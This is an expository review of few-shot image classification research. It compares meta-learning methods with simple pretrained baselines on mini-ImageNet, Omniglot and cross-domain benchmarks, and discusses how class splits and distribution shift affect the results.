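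On mini-ImageNet with five examples, the best method beats the worst by only 4.1 points. The baseline is last by only 0.2 points, and Baseline++ nearly matches relation networks without training on episodes. In 2016, the ordinary classifiers of Vinyals and colleagues trailed matching networks by almost 8 points on the same kind of task. Chen and colleagues concluded that earlier comparisons had seriously underestimated the baseline, mainly because they had trained it without augmentation.

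The success of Baseline++ suggested a reason for the remaining differences. Pulling the embeddings of one class together helps a shallow network, which scatters them widely. A deeper network groups them more tightly anyway, so the advantage should shrink with depth. Chen and colleagues tested this with four- and six-layer backbones and with ResNets of 10, 18 and 34 layers.

The gaps between methods shrank drastically on the bird photographs, but the pattern was less clear on mini-ImageNet. With five examples, both baselines improved as the backbone got deeper, while some meta-learning methods fell behind them. Chen and colleagues suggested that adapting to the novel classes matters more on mini-ImageNet because its classes are further apart in WordNet than bird species are.

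The shallow networks in this experiment received images of 84 × 84 pixels and the ResNets received images of 224 × 224, so part of the improvement may come from higher resolution rather than depth. This doesn't affect the comparison between methods at any one depth. However, two papers can both report "mini-ImageNet accuracy" even though one network received images with about seven times as many pixels as the other.

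### Freezing the backbone in MAML

If a good embedding explains most of the score, a method designed to adapt its embedding should score almost as well without adapting it. MAML is the natural test case because it adjusts every layer of the network to each support set. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu et al., 2019) distinguishes two explanations of MAML's success. In rapid learning, a few training steps from the initial weights change the features substantially to suit the new task. In feature reuse, the initial weights already produce useful features, and only the last layer needs to change to connect those features to the new classes.

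They trained a four-layer network with MAML in the usual way. At test time, they froze more and more of its layers, so that the frozen layers kept their initial weights in every episode. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Frozen layers | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| First | 46.5% | 63.0% |
| First two | 46.4% | 62.6% |
| First three | 46.3% | 61.2% |
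| All four | 46.3% | 61.0% |

Freezing the whole backbone lowers accuracy by 0.6 points with one example and 2.1 with five. Direct measurements also show that adaptation barely changes the backbone. Raghu and colleagues compared each layer's activity before and after adaptation, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The backbone layers scored above 0.9, while the last layer scored below 0.5.

Next, they stopped adapting the backbone to each task during training as well. The resulting method, ANIL (for "almost no inner loop"), adapts only the last layer. It reached 46.7% and 61.5% on mini-ImageNet, close to MAML, and did slightly better than MAML on 20-way Omniglot. Finally, they discarded the last layer at test time and classified each query by its cosine similarity to the support images, as matching networks do. With no weights changing in response to a new task, accuracy was 48.0% and 62.2%.

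This is strong evidence that MAML's score on the two benchmarks depends little on changing the features. The training method can still matter, since Raghu and colleagues found large differences when they applied the same cosine rule to backbones trained by other means.

| Training of the backbone | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| ANIL | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| Ordinary classification of all base classes | 39.7% | 54.4% |
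| None (random weights) | 32.9% | 43.2% |

The third row appears to contradict Tian and colleagues, whose ordinary classifier beat MAML by more than 6 points with a four-layer network. The details that raised the baseline's score earlier probably explain much of the conflict. The 54.4% is almost the same as the 54.5% that Chen and colleagues got without augmentation, and Raghu and colleagues used a narrower network and a simpler final classifier than Tian and colleagues. The result from Raghu and colleagues shows that episodes can produce better features than ordinary training in some settings, but not that they do so in general. In the last row, an untrained network given five examples already scores more than twice the chance level.

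The experiments also cover only small networks and tasks that resemble the training tasks. (The paper's appendix gives a split of 64, 12 and 24 classes, which differs from the standard one.) Raghu and colleagues suggest looking at more varied datasets, where adapting the features might help more. *Meta-ticket* (2022) provides some evidence that it does. It reports that BOIL, a variant of MAML that adapts the backbone instead of the last layer, beats both MAML and ANIL when the test images come from a different dataset, and concludes that feature reuse may be a poor strategy there. Mini-ImageNet may therefore favor methods that leave their features unchanged, even if doing so would make them perform worse on other datasets.

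### A frozen embedding and a linear classifier

Tian and colleagues left out meta-learning altogether, rather than removing parts of a meta-learning method, to test how well a good embedding could perform without it. As in the fine-tuning baseline, they trained a backbone on a single classification problem that merged all the base classes. They then froze the backbone and fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, in each test episode.

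With a ResNet-12, this gave 62.0% and 79.6%, about level with MetaOptNet, the best earlier method in their comparison. Self-distillation raised the scores to 64.8% and 82.1%, ahead of MetaOptNet. With a four-layer backbone, the simple version also beat most earlier methods that used networks of that size.

Several smaller experiments support the emphasis on the embedding. Replacing logistic regression with a nearest-neighbour rule barely changed one-shot accuracy once all the embeddings had the same length. Tian and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on the base images with self-supervised methods, which learn without labels, for instance by recognizing altered copies of the same picture. The better of two methods did surprisingly well, reaching 56.1% and 73.9%, against 57.6% and 73.8% for a network of the same size trained with labels. Adapting the backbone to the support set seemed to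 hurt accuracy. A frozen 28-layer network scored 61.1% on one-shot tasks, compared with 57.7% in earlier work that fine-tuned the same design.

Tian and colleagues took most of the competing scores from other papers, so their comparison with other methods is less controlled than the one by Chen and colleagues. Their whole lead over MetaOptNet on one-shot tasks comes from self-distillation, which the other methods did not use. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a top score in 2020 did not require meta-learning than that meta-learning is inferior. Prototypical networks with a ResNet-12, at 80.5%, score slightly above Tian and colleagues' method without distillation.

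Merging the classes works so well on this benchmark because the class of an image never depends on the task. A photograph of a lion is a lion in every episode that includes it, so all the small training tasks fit into one large task without contradiction. To test whether this mattered, Tian and colleagues trained a shared backbone with separate classifiers instead of a single classifier for all the base classes, and one-shot accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.5%. If one task required sorting the images by colour and another by shape, the two would not fit into a single list of classes. Tian and colleagues accordingly say that meta-learning may still be preferable in other areas, such as reinforcement learning.

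### Hiding the support labels

Huang and colleagues based a test on this fixed meaning of the classes. You could sort eight drawings of unfamiliar Mongolian characters into three classes without any labelled examples, because you already know that drawings of the same character belong together. But if the images were shapes that differ in outline, colour and border, several groupings would be reasonable, and you would need labelled examples to know which one is wanted. A benchmark that a method can solve without the support labels doesn't test whether the method can learn from them.

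Their method, Centroid Networks, trains a prototypical network in the normal way, with labels. At test time it proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the embeddings of the support images, with their labels hidden.
2. Sort the embeddings into N clusters of equal size and compute the centre of each.
3. Assign every query to the cluster with the nearest centre.
4. Reveal the support labels and give each cluster a class name, choosing the pairing that fits the labels best.

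The fourth step is needed for scoring because the clusters do not come with labels. The labels do not affect which images are grouped together. The table compares the five-shot accuracy of Centroid Networks with that of the prototypical networks they are based on.

| Benchmark | Backbone | With support labels | Without support labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5-way | Four layers | 99.7% | 99.1% |
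| Omniglot, 20-way | Four layers | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-way | Four layers | 71.3% | 57.6% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-way | ResNet-12 | 80.5% | 69.9% |

On Omniglot the labels make almost no difference. Huang and colleagues conclude that the benchmark can be solved without them, at least in its standard five-shot form with mixed alphabets. The labels clearly help on mini-ImageNet, where hiding them lowers accuracy by 10.7 points with the ResNet-12 and 13.8 with the four-layer network. But without labels the ResNet-12 keeps about four-fifths of its margin over guessing, and its 69.9% is higher than the 68.2% that prototypical networks achieved with labels in 2017. Without labels, the ResNet-12 scores 12.3 points higher than the four-layer network, which is about as much as the four-layer network gains from having labels.

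The method's clustering step relies on two pieces of information that a system in real use might lack, namely the number of classes and the fact that each has the same number of support images. A harder test, with unknown or unequal class sizes, would probably increase the value of the labels, while a better clustering method might reduce it. The 10.7 points are therefore not a fixed measure of how much learning from labels mini-ImageNet requires.

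The experiment can't be extended to one-shot tasks. With one support image per class, each image forms its own cluster, so naming the clusters reveals all the hidden labels and the two conditions would be identical. The labels then only name the five images, and the rest of the task depends on whether the embedding places each query near the right one.

Huang and colleagues found a wider gap when they trained on mini-ImageNet and tested on bird species. Hiding the labels lowered the ResNet-12's accuracy by 16.8 points, from 61.4% to 44.6%. An embedding learned from everyday objects groups birds less reliably by species, so accuracy depends more on the support labels.

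## Is testing on unseen classes a test of distribution shift?

Omniglot and mini-ImageNet keep their test classes out of training, but in each benchmark the training and test classes come from the same collection of images. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a distribution shift. If it does, a good mini-ImageNet score is some evidence of robustness; otherwise, robustness needs a separate test.

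Setlur and colleagues think that testing on unseen classes is a test of distribution shift, because no test task shares a class with any training task. They cite Lee and colleagues (2020) for the opposite view, that a test is out-of-distribution only if the novel classes come from a different dataset, such as bird photographs for a model trained on ImageNet.

Several later papers take a view closer to that of Lee and colleagues. *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) describes the standard mini-ImageNet test as having little distribution shift because its training and test classes are closely related. Researchers who adapt vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, often run two separate tests. In *Guided Prompt Evolution for Vision-Language Models Adaptation* (2026), one test uses the half of a dataset's classes that the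 model did not train on. Another tests robustness to distribution shift on four variants of ImageNet, which contain unfamiliar images of familiar classes. *PERL* (2026) makes the same division. *From Channel Bias to Feature Redundancy* (2023) takes a middle position, in which tasks can shift in their categories, kind of image or granularity (how fine the distinctions between classes are).

### Could one distribution produce both sets of tasks?

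Setlur and colleagues argue that the training and test tasks did not all come from a single distribution. If one distribution had generated them by repeatedly drawing a few classes from a pool, that pool would have to contain the 100 classes of mini-ImageNet, but it could be much larger. They show that the actual benchmark would be an extremely improbable result for a pool of any size.

Take a pool of exactly 100 classes, 20 of which appear in the test. A 5-way training task avoids all 20 only if its five classes come from the other 80. The probability of this is

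(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32.

A single randomly drawn task could easily contain no test classes. The probability that ten such tasks all contain none is about 1 in 90,000, and for 1,000 tasks it is about 10⁻⁴⁹⁶. Researchers train on at least 1,000 tasks, and none of those tasks contains a test class.

If the training tasks were drawn from a much larger pool of classes, they could easily miss 20 particular classes, but they would then contain far more classes than they do. A thousand 5-way tasks draw a class 5,000 times, which would give about 3,160 different classes on average from a pool of 5,000. Mini-ImageNet's training tasks contain only 64 classes, however many tasks we draw.

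The formal proof doesn't require all classes to be equally likely. If each class in a pool of L turns up at least half as often as it would in a uniform draw, about 2.4 × L training tasks and the same number of test tasks have at least a 99% chance of sharing a class. For a pool of 100 classes, that is about 240 tasks of each kind.

### Class or task as the unit

The proof is sound, but it applies only when whole tasks are drawn independently. Benchmark designers instead split the classes first and then draw tasks from each group. Whether this creates a distribution shift depends on whether we treat the class or the task as the unit of sampling.

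Suppose that mini-ImageNet's classes are a random sample of the things people photograph, and that the test classes were chosen from them at random. If each class is treated as a single example, a novel class is like a new test photograph in ordinary machine learning. The model has not seen it, but it comes from the same source as the training examples, so testing on it is no more a distribution shift than testing on a new photograph. Before the split is made, even the training and test tasks have the same distribution, because any five classes are as likely to appear together in a training task as in a test task.

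Setlur and colleagues treat the task as the unit of analysis and the class split as fixed. They point out that splitting classes at random is not the same as splitting tasks at random. Other researchers may have overlooked this difference when they assumed that training and test tasks come from the same distribution.

Both descriptions are correct, but they give very different impressions of how much training data there is. The 64 base classes form about 7.6 million sets of five. Training on all of these gives a model millions of tasks but still only 64 classes, so it can become very good at the training tasks without learning much about classes in general.

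The class-based view also requires the classes to be split at random. The original 2016 mini-ImageNet doesn't meet this condition, because its classes were split in numerical order. Omniglot's original split keeps whole alphabets together, so it is mostly alphabets, not individual characters, that are assigned at random.

### Rankings on familiar and unfamiliar classes

To find out whether the distinction matters in practice, Setlur and colleagues compared methods on tests where the training and test tasks come from the same distribution. One test used FEMNIST, a collection of handwriting from about 3,500 people. Each writer is a task in which the model is given one example of every character that the person wrote and must classify the person's other examples. They trained on 2,509 writers and tested on 538 others, who wrote the same set of characters.

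Their other test uses photographs of shoes from the Zappos dataset and imitates an online shop. Each task represents a customer who likes shoes with two particular attributes, such as a high heel and a pointed toe. The model must separate these shoes from all others. Training and test customers have preferences drawn at random from the same 36 attributes.

Two of the four methods in the table are versions of MetaOptNet, one with a support vector machine and one with ridge regression, both simple linear classifiers. The FEMNIST column has one support image per class, and the other columns have five.

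| Method | FEMNIST | Shoes, 1,000 training tasks | Shoes, 50 training tasks | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 94.7% | 86.6% | 77.7% | 76.2% |
| MetaOptNet, ridge regression | 94.7% | 85.6% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
| MetaOptNet, support vector machine | 94.2% | 85.1% | 74.1% | 77.7% |
| First-order MAML | – | 80.1% | 69.9% | 76.0% |

The top three methods on the shoe tasks rank in the opposite order on mini-ImageNet, and MAML is last on both. With 50 training tasks, prototypical networks beat the support vector machine by 3.6 points on shoes but trail it by 1.5 points on mini-ImageNet. The FEMNIST scores are little help in ranking the methods, since they differ by only half a point and each has a margin of error of about 0.4.

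However, besides the overlap of classes, the shoe tasks differ from mini-ImageNet in having two classes instead of five and in having correct labels that depend on the customer. Setlur and colleagues also tested the methods on 30 attributes that were absent from training. They had split the attributes so that few shoes combined some from both groups. For instance, women's shoes, sandals and high heels were in the training group, and men's shoes, loafers and laces were in the test group. Accuracy was about 12 points lower for every method, but the ranking stayed the same. Unseen attributes alone therefore cannot fully explain why the ranking reverses on mini-ImageNet, which suggests that the other differences between the tasks matter.

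Setlur and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment that changed only the classes. For each base class of mini-ImageNet, they found about 700 unused photographs in ImageNet. They tested the same trained models on new tasks made from these photographs and on the usual tasks with novel classes. On the base classes, the four methods ranked as they had on shoes, with prototypical networks first. Two methods based on ordinary classification training beat all four on the novel classes, but neither beat prototypical networks on the base classes. The ranking also depended on the choice of classes in three other benchmarks.

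Training prototypical networks with extra classes per episode, as Snell and colleagues did, raised accuracy on novel classes but lowered it on new photographs of base classes, where 5-way episodes worked better. A lower learning rate had the same effect on MAML, as did always using the same support images for each base class.

Setlur and colleagues also mixed base and novel classes within a task and gradually raised the share of novel ones. Accuracy never improved as the share rose. On mini-ImageNet, the ranking of methods on base classes mostly held until about a fifth of the classes were novel. Most pairs of methods swapped places at most once, so the effect on the ranking depends on how different the test tasks are.

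These experiments show that a mini-ImageNet ranking is a poor guide to choosing a model for familiar classes, as in a handwriting app with new users. They are weaker evidence that the benchmark tests robustness. A network trained on 600 labelled photographs of lions can recognize a lion with little help from a support set, so a test on base classes partly measures what the network already knows. Any test of learning new classes has to remove that advantage. The resulting change in accuracy comes from the classes being new, so it doesn't measure how the model would handle a different kind of image.

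### Pre-training on the same kind of image

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues kept the test classes unseen throughout and measured how much a model gains from training on images of the same kind. They define a domain as a distribution over images and their labels. Borrowing from the theory of domain adaptation, they describe the error on new tasks roughly as

target error ≲ source error + ½ × discrepancy + residual.

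The source is the dataset used for pre-training. The discrepancy measures how differently the embeddings of the two image collections are distributed, and the residual is the error that the best single predictor for both domains would still make. Few-shot benchmarks use different classes for training and testing but leave the discrepancy small. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues use this relation only as a guide, because the established theory doesn't directly cover tasks with new classes.

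Their experiments used eight datasets: Omniglot, mini-ImageNet, CIFAR-FS (another set of small photographs), medical scans, music notation, and three collections of Greek, Egyptian and East Asian characters. They trained matching, prototypical and relation networks on 5-way and 20-way tasks with one, five or ten examples per class. Each experiment had 4,000 test episodes and ran five times.

They compared three ways of preparing a model. Without pre-training, the model learned only from each episode's support set. With in-domain pre-training, it first trained on other classes of the same dataset, as the standard benchmarks allow. With out-of-domain pre-training, it first trained on labelled images from one of the other datasets. The table gives the gain in percentage points over no pre-training, before any further adaptation to the support set.

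| Test dataset | In-domain gain | Out-of-domain gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 33.41 | 23.75 | 9.66 |
| CIFAR-FS | 13.43 | 10.45 | 2.98 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 9.97 | 7.95 | 2.02 |

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues call the 9.66 points an optimistic bias. They argue that few-shot learning is meant for situations where data of the right kind is scarce, so benchmarks should not provide a large labelled set. How far this objection applies depends on the application. A bird-identification app that adds new species may well have thousands of labelled bird photographs, while a clinic studying a rare condition may have no comparable scans.

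The size of the bias also varies greatly. In-domain training raised accuracy by about 37 to 46 points on Omniglot and the four other sets of symbols, much more than training on other domains did. On mini-ImageNet, it beat out-of-domain training by only 2 points. This small gap doesn't show that the source hardly matters for photographs in general, because Galan-Cuenca and colleagues rescaled all images to 40 × 40 pixels to use the same network for every dataset, and mini-ImageNet gained little from any pre-training, which left little room for a difference.

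Even for tests on Omniglot, training on the same dataset was not always best. On 5-way 1-shot tasks, training on Omniglot gave 62.3% accuracy, while training on one of the seven other datasets gave 43.4% on average. On 20-way 5-shot tasks, training on Omniglot gave 61.7%, while the other datasets averaged 53.8% and ranged from 45.5% to 72.6%.

These scores are far below the usual ones for Omniglot. In 2016, Vinyals and colleagues reached 98.1% on 5-way 1-shot tasks with matching networks. They shrank the drawings even further, to 28 × 28 pixels, so low resolution can't explain the lower scores here. Pre-training may have been too short, at only 4,000 episodes. The difference between in-domain and out-of-domain training could be larger or smaller for fully trained networks.

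The average gain from out-of-domain training is also uncertain. The paper's appendix averages over all pairs of datasets and reports 20.35 points instead of 23.75, which would widen the difference to about 13 points. The gain was less reliable on harder tasks, averaging 23.64 points on 5-way tasks but 10 on 20-way tasks, where out-of-domain training lowered accuracy on photographs.

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues then tested whether adapting to the support set could make up for training on a different domain. After out-of-domain training, adapting raised accuracy by 3.80 points with one example per class, 9.12 with five and 10.15 with ten. After in-domain training, it lowered accuracy by 0.45 points with one example and raised it by only 3.19 with ten. This fits the earlier finding that MAML barely needs to change its features on mini-ImageNet, since adapting is less useful when the training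 images already resemble the test images.

Pre-training on out-of-domain images worked almost as well without labels. One version treated each unlabelled image as its own class and used altered copies of it as support images. With adaptation, this raised accuracy by 27.71 points over no pre-training, compared with 27.97 points with real labels. Sorting the unlabelled images into 1,000 clusters and treating each cluster as a class raised accuracy by 24.98 points.

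The choice of source dataset mattered more than the labels, with the best source beating the worst by 11.2 points on average. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues combined several measures of similarity between datasets into one score for choosing a source in advance. The sources it selected fell a median of 1.37 points short of the best source. Preferring a source of the same general category came within 2.41 points. They picked the combined score because it matched the gains in this experiment, so it still needs to be tested on new datasets.

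The study separates new classes from new kinds of image, but it can't measure how much new classes lower performance, because none of its models trained on the test classes. The experiment with unused ImageNet photographs does measure this. Together, the two papers suggest that unseen classes do change the task distribution, but that a model can perform well despite this change and still depend heavily on images that resemble its training data.

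### Splits that enlarge the shift

A benchmark can draw all its classes from one image collection and still make the test classes less like the training classes. Vinyals and colleagues did this in 2016 by removing dog breeds from training and testing on them. For comparison, they ran a second test that removed 118 random classes instead. The table gives accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks. The plain features come from a network trained as an ordinary classifier, not on episodes.

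| Method | Random split, training classes | Random split, removed classes | Dog split, training classes | Dog split, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain features | 92.6% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 59.8% |
| Matching networks | 97.0% | 93.2% | 96.4% | 58.8% |

With the random split, accuracy is 4 to 5 percentage points lower on the removed classes than on the training classes. With the dog split, it is 30 points lower for plain features and almost 38 points lower for matching networks. Matching networks outperform plain features by 5.6 points on the removed random classes but trail them by one point on dogs.

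Part of this drop is unrelated to the network's training, since telling five dog breeds apart is harder than telling five random objects apart. A network trained on all of ImageNet's classes scored about 99% on the dog tasks, so the photographs contain enough information to solve them, but that network had learned the exact breeds in the test. Separating the effect of task difficulty from the effect of training would require testing a network on dog-only tasks after training it on some breeds and not others.

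Two later benchmarks, FC100 and tieredImageNet, also split classes by broader category. FC100 uses the photographs of CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader groups. It uses 12 groups (60 classes) for training and four groups (20 classes) each for validation and testing. CIFAR-FS, by contrast, splits the same 100 classes at random. TieredImageNet is a larger selection from ImageNet, with 351 base classes, and uses the WordNet hierarchy to keep related classes on the same side of the split.

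In *Embedding Adaptation is Still Needed for Few-Shot Learning*, Arnold and Sha (2021) wanted to control the difficulty of a split without relying on human-defined categories.

1. Train a network on all the classes of a dataset and average the embeddings of each class's images. This network serves only to design the split.
2. Place two movable centres among these averages, one for training and one for testing. A class's distance from each centre determines its probability under the corresponding distribution, p_train or p_test.
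3. Adjust the centres to minimize J = −Σ log ½(p_train(y) + p_test(y)) + (D − R)², where the sum runs over all classes y. The first part groups the classes around the centres. The second keeps D, a measure of how far the two distributions diverge, close to a chosen value R.
4. Assign the 60% of classes that best fit the training distribution to training, and divide the rest alternately between testing and validation.

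An R of zero gives a random split. Arnold and Sha used 0.04 for an easy split and 0.96 for a hard one. The groups reflect appearance more than meaning. Traffic lights and theatres were close together, apparently because photographs of both contain a lot of red, while orangutans and macaques were far apart.

They then trained new networks on each split. The table gives accuracy on 5-way tasks with five examples. The last column is for a network that was trained to classify all the base classes at once and then used prototypes to classify the novel ones. MAML needed too much compute to run on tieredImageNet.

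| Dataset and split | MAML | ANIL | Prototypical networks | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, random | 73.2% | 69.8% | 71.1% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-100, easy | 65.2% | 59.4% | 63.7% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100, hard | 55.7% | 49.3% | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-100, FC100 split | 51.5% | 50.1% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Mini-ImageNet, standard | 72.6% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 71.9% |
| Mini-ImageNet, random | 72.3% | 62.8% | 69.7% | 72.0% |
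| Mini-ImageNet, easy | 67.9% | 62.0% | 66.6% | 70.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, hard | 62.3% | 54.4% | 60.4% | 61.9% |
| TieredImageNet, random | – | 80.6% | 85.5% | 87.0% |
| TieredImageNet, easy | – | 76.6% | 84.3% | 85.5% |
| TieredImageNet, standard | – | 74.8% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| TieredImageNet, hard | – | 73.2% | 78.6% | 81.9% |

The standard mini-ImageNet split is about as easy as a random one. The hard split uses the same 100 classes and photographs but lowers accuracy by 10 to 11 points for every method. Much of a benchmark's difficulty therefore depends on which classes its designers put in the test.

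Splitting classes by category rather than at random lowers the accuracy of prototypical networks by 20 points on CIFAR-100 (the FC100 split), but by only about 5 points on tieredImageNet (its standard split). With the same backbone, scores are also higher on tieredImageNet's standard split than on mini-ImageNet's, although tieredImageNet separates related classes more strictly. Its much larger number of base classes probably helps. A lower score on one benchmark than on another therefore doesn't show that the shift is larger.

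As with the dogs, a hard split makes the test classes both more distant from the training classes and more similar to one another. Arnold and Sha intended both effects, so the fall in accuracy measures overall difficulty and not the shift alone. They also caution that their measure of divergence poorly predicts how difficult an individual task will be.

They use the splits to argue that methods that adapt their features to the support set lose less accuracy when the test classes are less familiar. On CIFAR-100, MAML's lead over prototypical networks grows from 2 points on the random split to 5 on the hard one. MAML's accuracy falls by 11.5 points per unit of divergence, against 14.9 for prototypical networks. The evidence on mini-ImageNet is much weaker, because the rates are 6.7 and 7.2 and MAML already leads on the standard split.

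Fine-tuning the whole network produced larger gains. On the hard splits, five training steps on the support set raised the accuracy of the ordinarily trained network from 61.9% to 70.5% on mini-ImageNet and from 53.0% to 71.0% on CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that a frozen embedding is not enough for these tasks. But Arnold and Sha did not report the same comparison on the random or easy splits, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the shift.

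## Do results carry over to other kinds of image?

Even a hard split of one image collection leaves the style and source of the images much the same. Cross-domain tests also change the style and source. Researchers usually still train on Omniglot or mini-ImageNet for these tests, so they can check whether the method that scores best on the standard benchmark is also best on other kinds of image.

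### From Omniglot to other handwriting

In 2016, Vinyals and colleagues trained matching networks on Omniglot and tested them on the MNIST digits, with one example of each digit. Matching networks got 72% right. Siamese networks, which learn to judge whether two images belong to the same class, got 70% in an earlier paper, and the features of an ordinary classifier got 63%. All three are far above chance, which is 10%, but matching networks had reached 93.8% on Omniglot with 20 classes to choose from. Their lead over the ordinary classifier also shrank, from at least 20 points on that Omniglot test to 9 on MNIST.

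Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on EMNIST, which contains handwritten letters as well as digits. They removed the Latin alphabet from Omniglot, trained a four-layer backbone on the other 1,597 characters without rotations, and inverted EMNIST's colours to match Omniglot's. They used 31 of the 62 EMNIST classes for validation and the other 31 for testing. The table gives accuracy on 5-way tasks. The Omniglot scores come from separate models trained with rotations.

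| Method | Omniglot, one example | Omniglot, five | EMNIST, one example | EMNIST, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline | 94.9% | 99.1% | 63.9% | 86.0% |
| Baseline++ | 95.4% | 99.4% | 64.7% | 87.3% |
| Matching networks | 97.8% | 99.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% |
| Prototypical networks | 98.0% | 99.2% | 70.4% | 87.0% |
| MAML | 98.6% | 99.5% | 72.0% | 88.2% |
| Relation networks | 97.2% | 99.3% | 75.6% | 88.9% |

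With one example per class, relation networks score lowest of the four meta-learning methods on Omniglot but highest on EMNIST. Even so, their error rate rises from under 3% to over 24%. Part of this increase may come from harder tasks, since EMNIST includes lookalikes such as the digit 0 and the letter O. Chen and colleagues did not train a model on EMNIST for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the increase is due to distribution shift.

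Meta-learning clearly helps on EMNIST with one example per class, but with five, all six methods are within 3 points of each other. Chen and colleagues think that the baselines overfitted to the training characters because they were trained without data augmentation, and that extra support images reduce the harm.

### From everyday objects to birds

For photographs, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on mini-ImageNet and tested them on 50 bird species, with five examples per class. They used 50 other bird species for validation. The table compares the results with those of models trained and tested on a single dataset.

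| Method | Mini-ImageNet only | Mini-ImageNet to birds | Birds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline | 74.27% | 65.57% | 82.85% |
| Baseline++ | 75.68% | 62.04% | 83.58% |
| Prototypical networks | 73.68% | 62.02% | 86.64% |
| Relation networks | 69.83% | 57.71% | 84.05% |
| Matching networks | 68.88% | 53.07% | 84.45% |
| MAML | 65.72% | 51.34% | 83.47% |

The baseline ranks last among the methods when all the training images are birds, but first when none are. Its score falls by 17 points when it is trained on mini-ImageNet instead of birds, while the scores of matching networks and MAML fall by more than 30.

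The six methods rank in the same order on mini-ImageNet and in the cross-domain test, except that the two baselines swap places. But this holds only when both tests use the same backbone. With a four-layer backbone, the baseline came last on mini-ImageNet, so a researcher relying on that result would have rejected the method that worked best on birds.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to too little adaptation. Meta-learning methods are trained to use support sets, but all the support sets they train on come from mini-ImageNet. At test time, matching networks don't adapt and MAML takes only a few training steps, while the baseline takes 100. Baseline++ may do worse than the plain baseline because packing each class tightly together makes the features less adaptable.

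To test this explanation, they added adaptation steps to the meta-learning methods. For matching and prototypical networks, they froze the backbone and trained a new linear classifier on the support set. They ran MAML for 100 adaptation steps. For relation networks, they split each class's five support images into three support and two query images, and trained the comparison network on them.

Matching networks and MAML improved greatly with adaptation, especially on birds. The result for matching networks is good evidence that lack of adaptation had hurt accuracy, because adaptation changed only their classifier, not their features. Relation networks gained less, and prototypical networks could even lose accuracy when the test images resembled the training images. Lack of adaptation also doesn't explain why prototypical networks, which don't adapt, matched Baseline++ on birds.

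### Leaves, satellite images, skin and X-rays

Photographs of birds still look much like those in mini-ImageNet. *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2019) introduced BSCD-FSL to test larger changes, using four datasets that differ from ordinary photographs in up to three ways.

| Dataset | Task | Perspective | Natural scene | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
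| CropDiseases | Identify plant diseases from leaves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EuroSAT | Identify land use from satellite images | No | Yes | Yes |
| ISIC 2018 | Identify types of skin lesion | No | No | Yes |
| ChestX | Diagnose chest X-rays | No | No | No |

Every method trains a ResNet-10 on the base classes of mini-ImageNet and uses no images from the four datasets before testing. The tasks are 5-way, with 5, 20 or 50 examples and 15 queries per class. Guo and colleagues test all methods on the same 600 episodes for each of the 12 combinations of dataset and number of examples. They leave open how to choose settings such as the learning rate, since settings that work well on validation images from mini-ImageNet may not work well on X-rays.

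They compared meta-learning with the fine-tuning baseline, which keeps the backbone frozen, and with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every layer to the support set. As a control, they fitted a linear classifier to the features of an untrained network with random weights. The table gives accuracy with five examples per class, then the average over all 12 combinations.

| Method | Leaves | Satellite | Skin | X-rays | Average of all 12 |
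|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching networks | 66.4% | 64.5% | 36.7% | 22.4% | 50.2% |
| Relation networks | 69.0% | 61.3% | 39.4% | 23.0% | 54.5% |
| MetaOptNet | 68.4% | 64.4% | 36.3% | 22.5% | 57.4% |
| Prototypical networks | 79.7% | 73.3% | 39.6% | 24.1% | 59.8% |
| MAML | 78.1% | 71.7% | 40.1% | 23.5% | – |
| Untrained network | 69.7% | 58.0% | 37.9% | 21.8% | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuning baseline | 87.5% | 75.7% | 43.6% | 25.4% | 64.2% |
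| Full fine-tuning | 89.3% | 79.1% | 48.1% | 26.0% | 67.2% |

Full fine-tuning beats the best meta-learning method by 7.5 points on average. The paper's abstract says meta-learning trails by 12.8%, which appears to be a relative figure, because tuning only the last layer gives an average accuracy of 67.4%, 12.8% more than the 59.8% of prototypical networks. *Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences* also ranks a frozen backbone with a linear classifier above the meta-learning methods on this benchmark.

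MAML ran out of memory with 50 examples per class. Guo and colleagues give its average as 38.8%, but this counts the four missing results as zero. On the eight combinations it completed, MAML averages 58.1%, the same as prototypical networks.

Their most striking result is that matching networks did worse than the untrained network, but this depends on some odd scores. Matching networks' accuracy falls from 77.1% with 20 examples to 54.4% with 50 on satellite images, and from 76.4% to 58.5% on leaves. More examples shouldn't do so much harm, so those runs may have had a technical problem. Without the 50-example tests, matching networks and the untrained network both average 51.6%, which is still poor for a trained model.

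Accuracy falls from leaves to satellite images, skin lesions and X-rays, in the order that the three criteria predict. Guo and colleagues take this to confirm that their datasets are increasingly far from natural images. However, the untrained network's accuracy falls in the same order, and it has no training images for the test images to differ from, so much of the pattern must come from the difficulty of the tasks.

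A better measure of transfer is how much training on mini-ImageNet adds to the untrained network's score. With a frozen backbone and five examples, it adds about 18 points each on leaves and satellite images, 6 on skin lesions and 4 on X-rays. Training on everyday photographs therefore helps less with the medical images.

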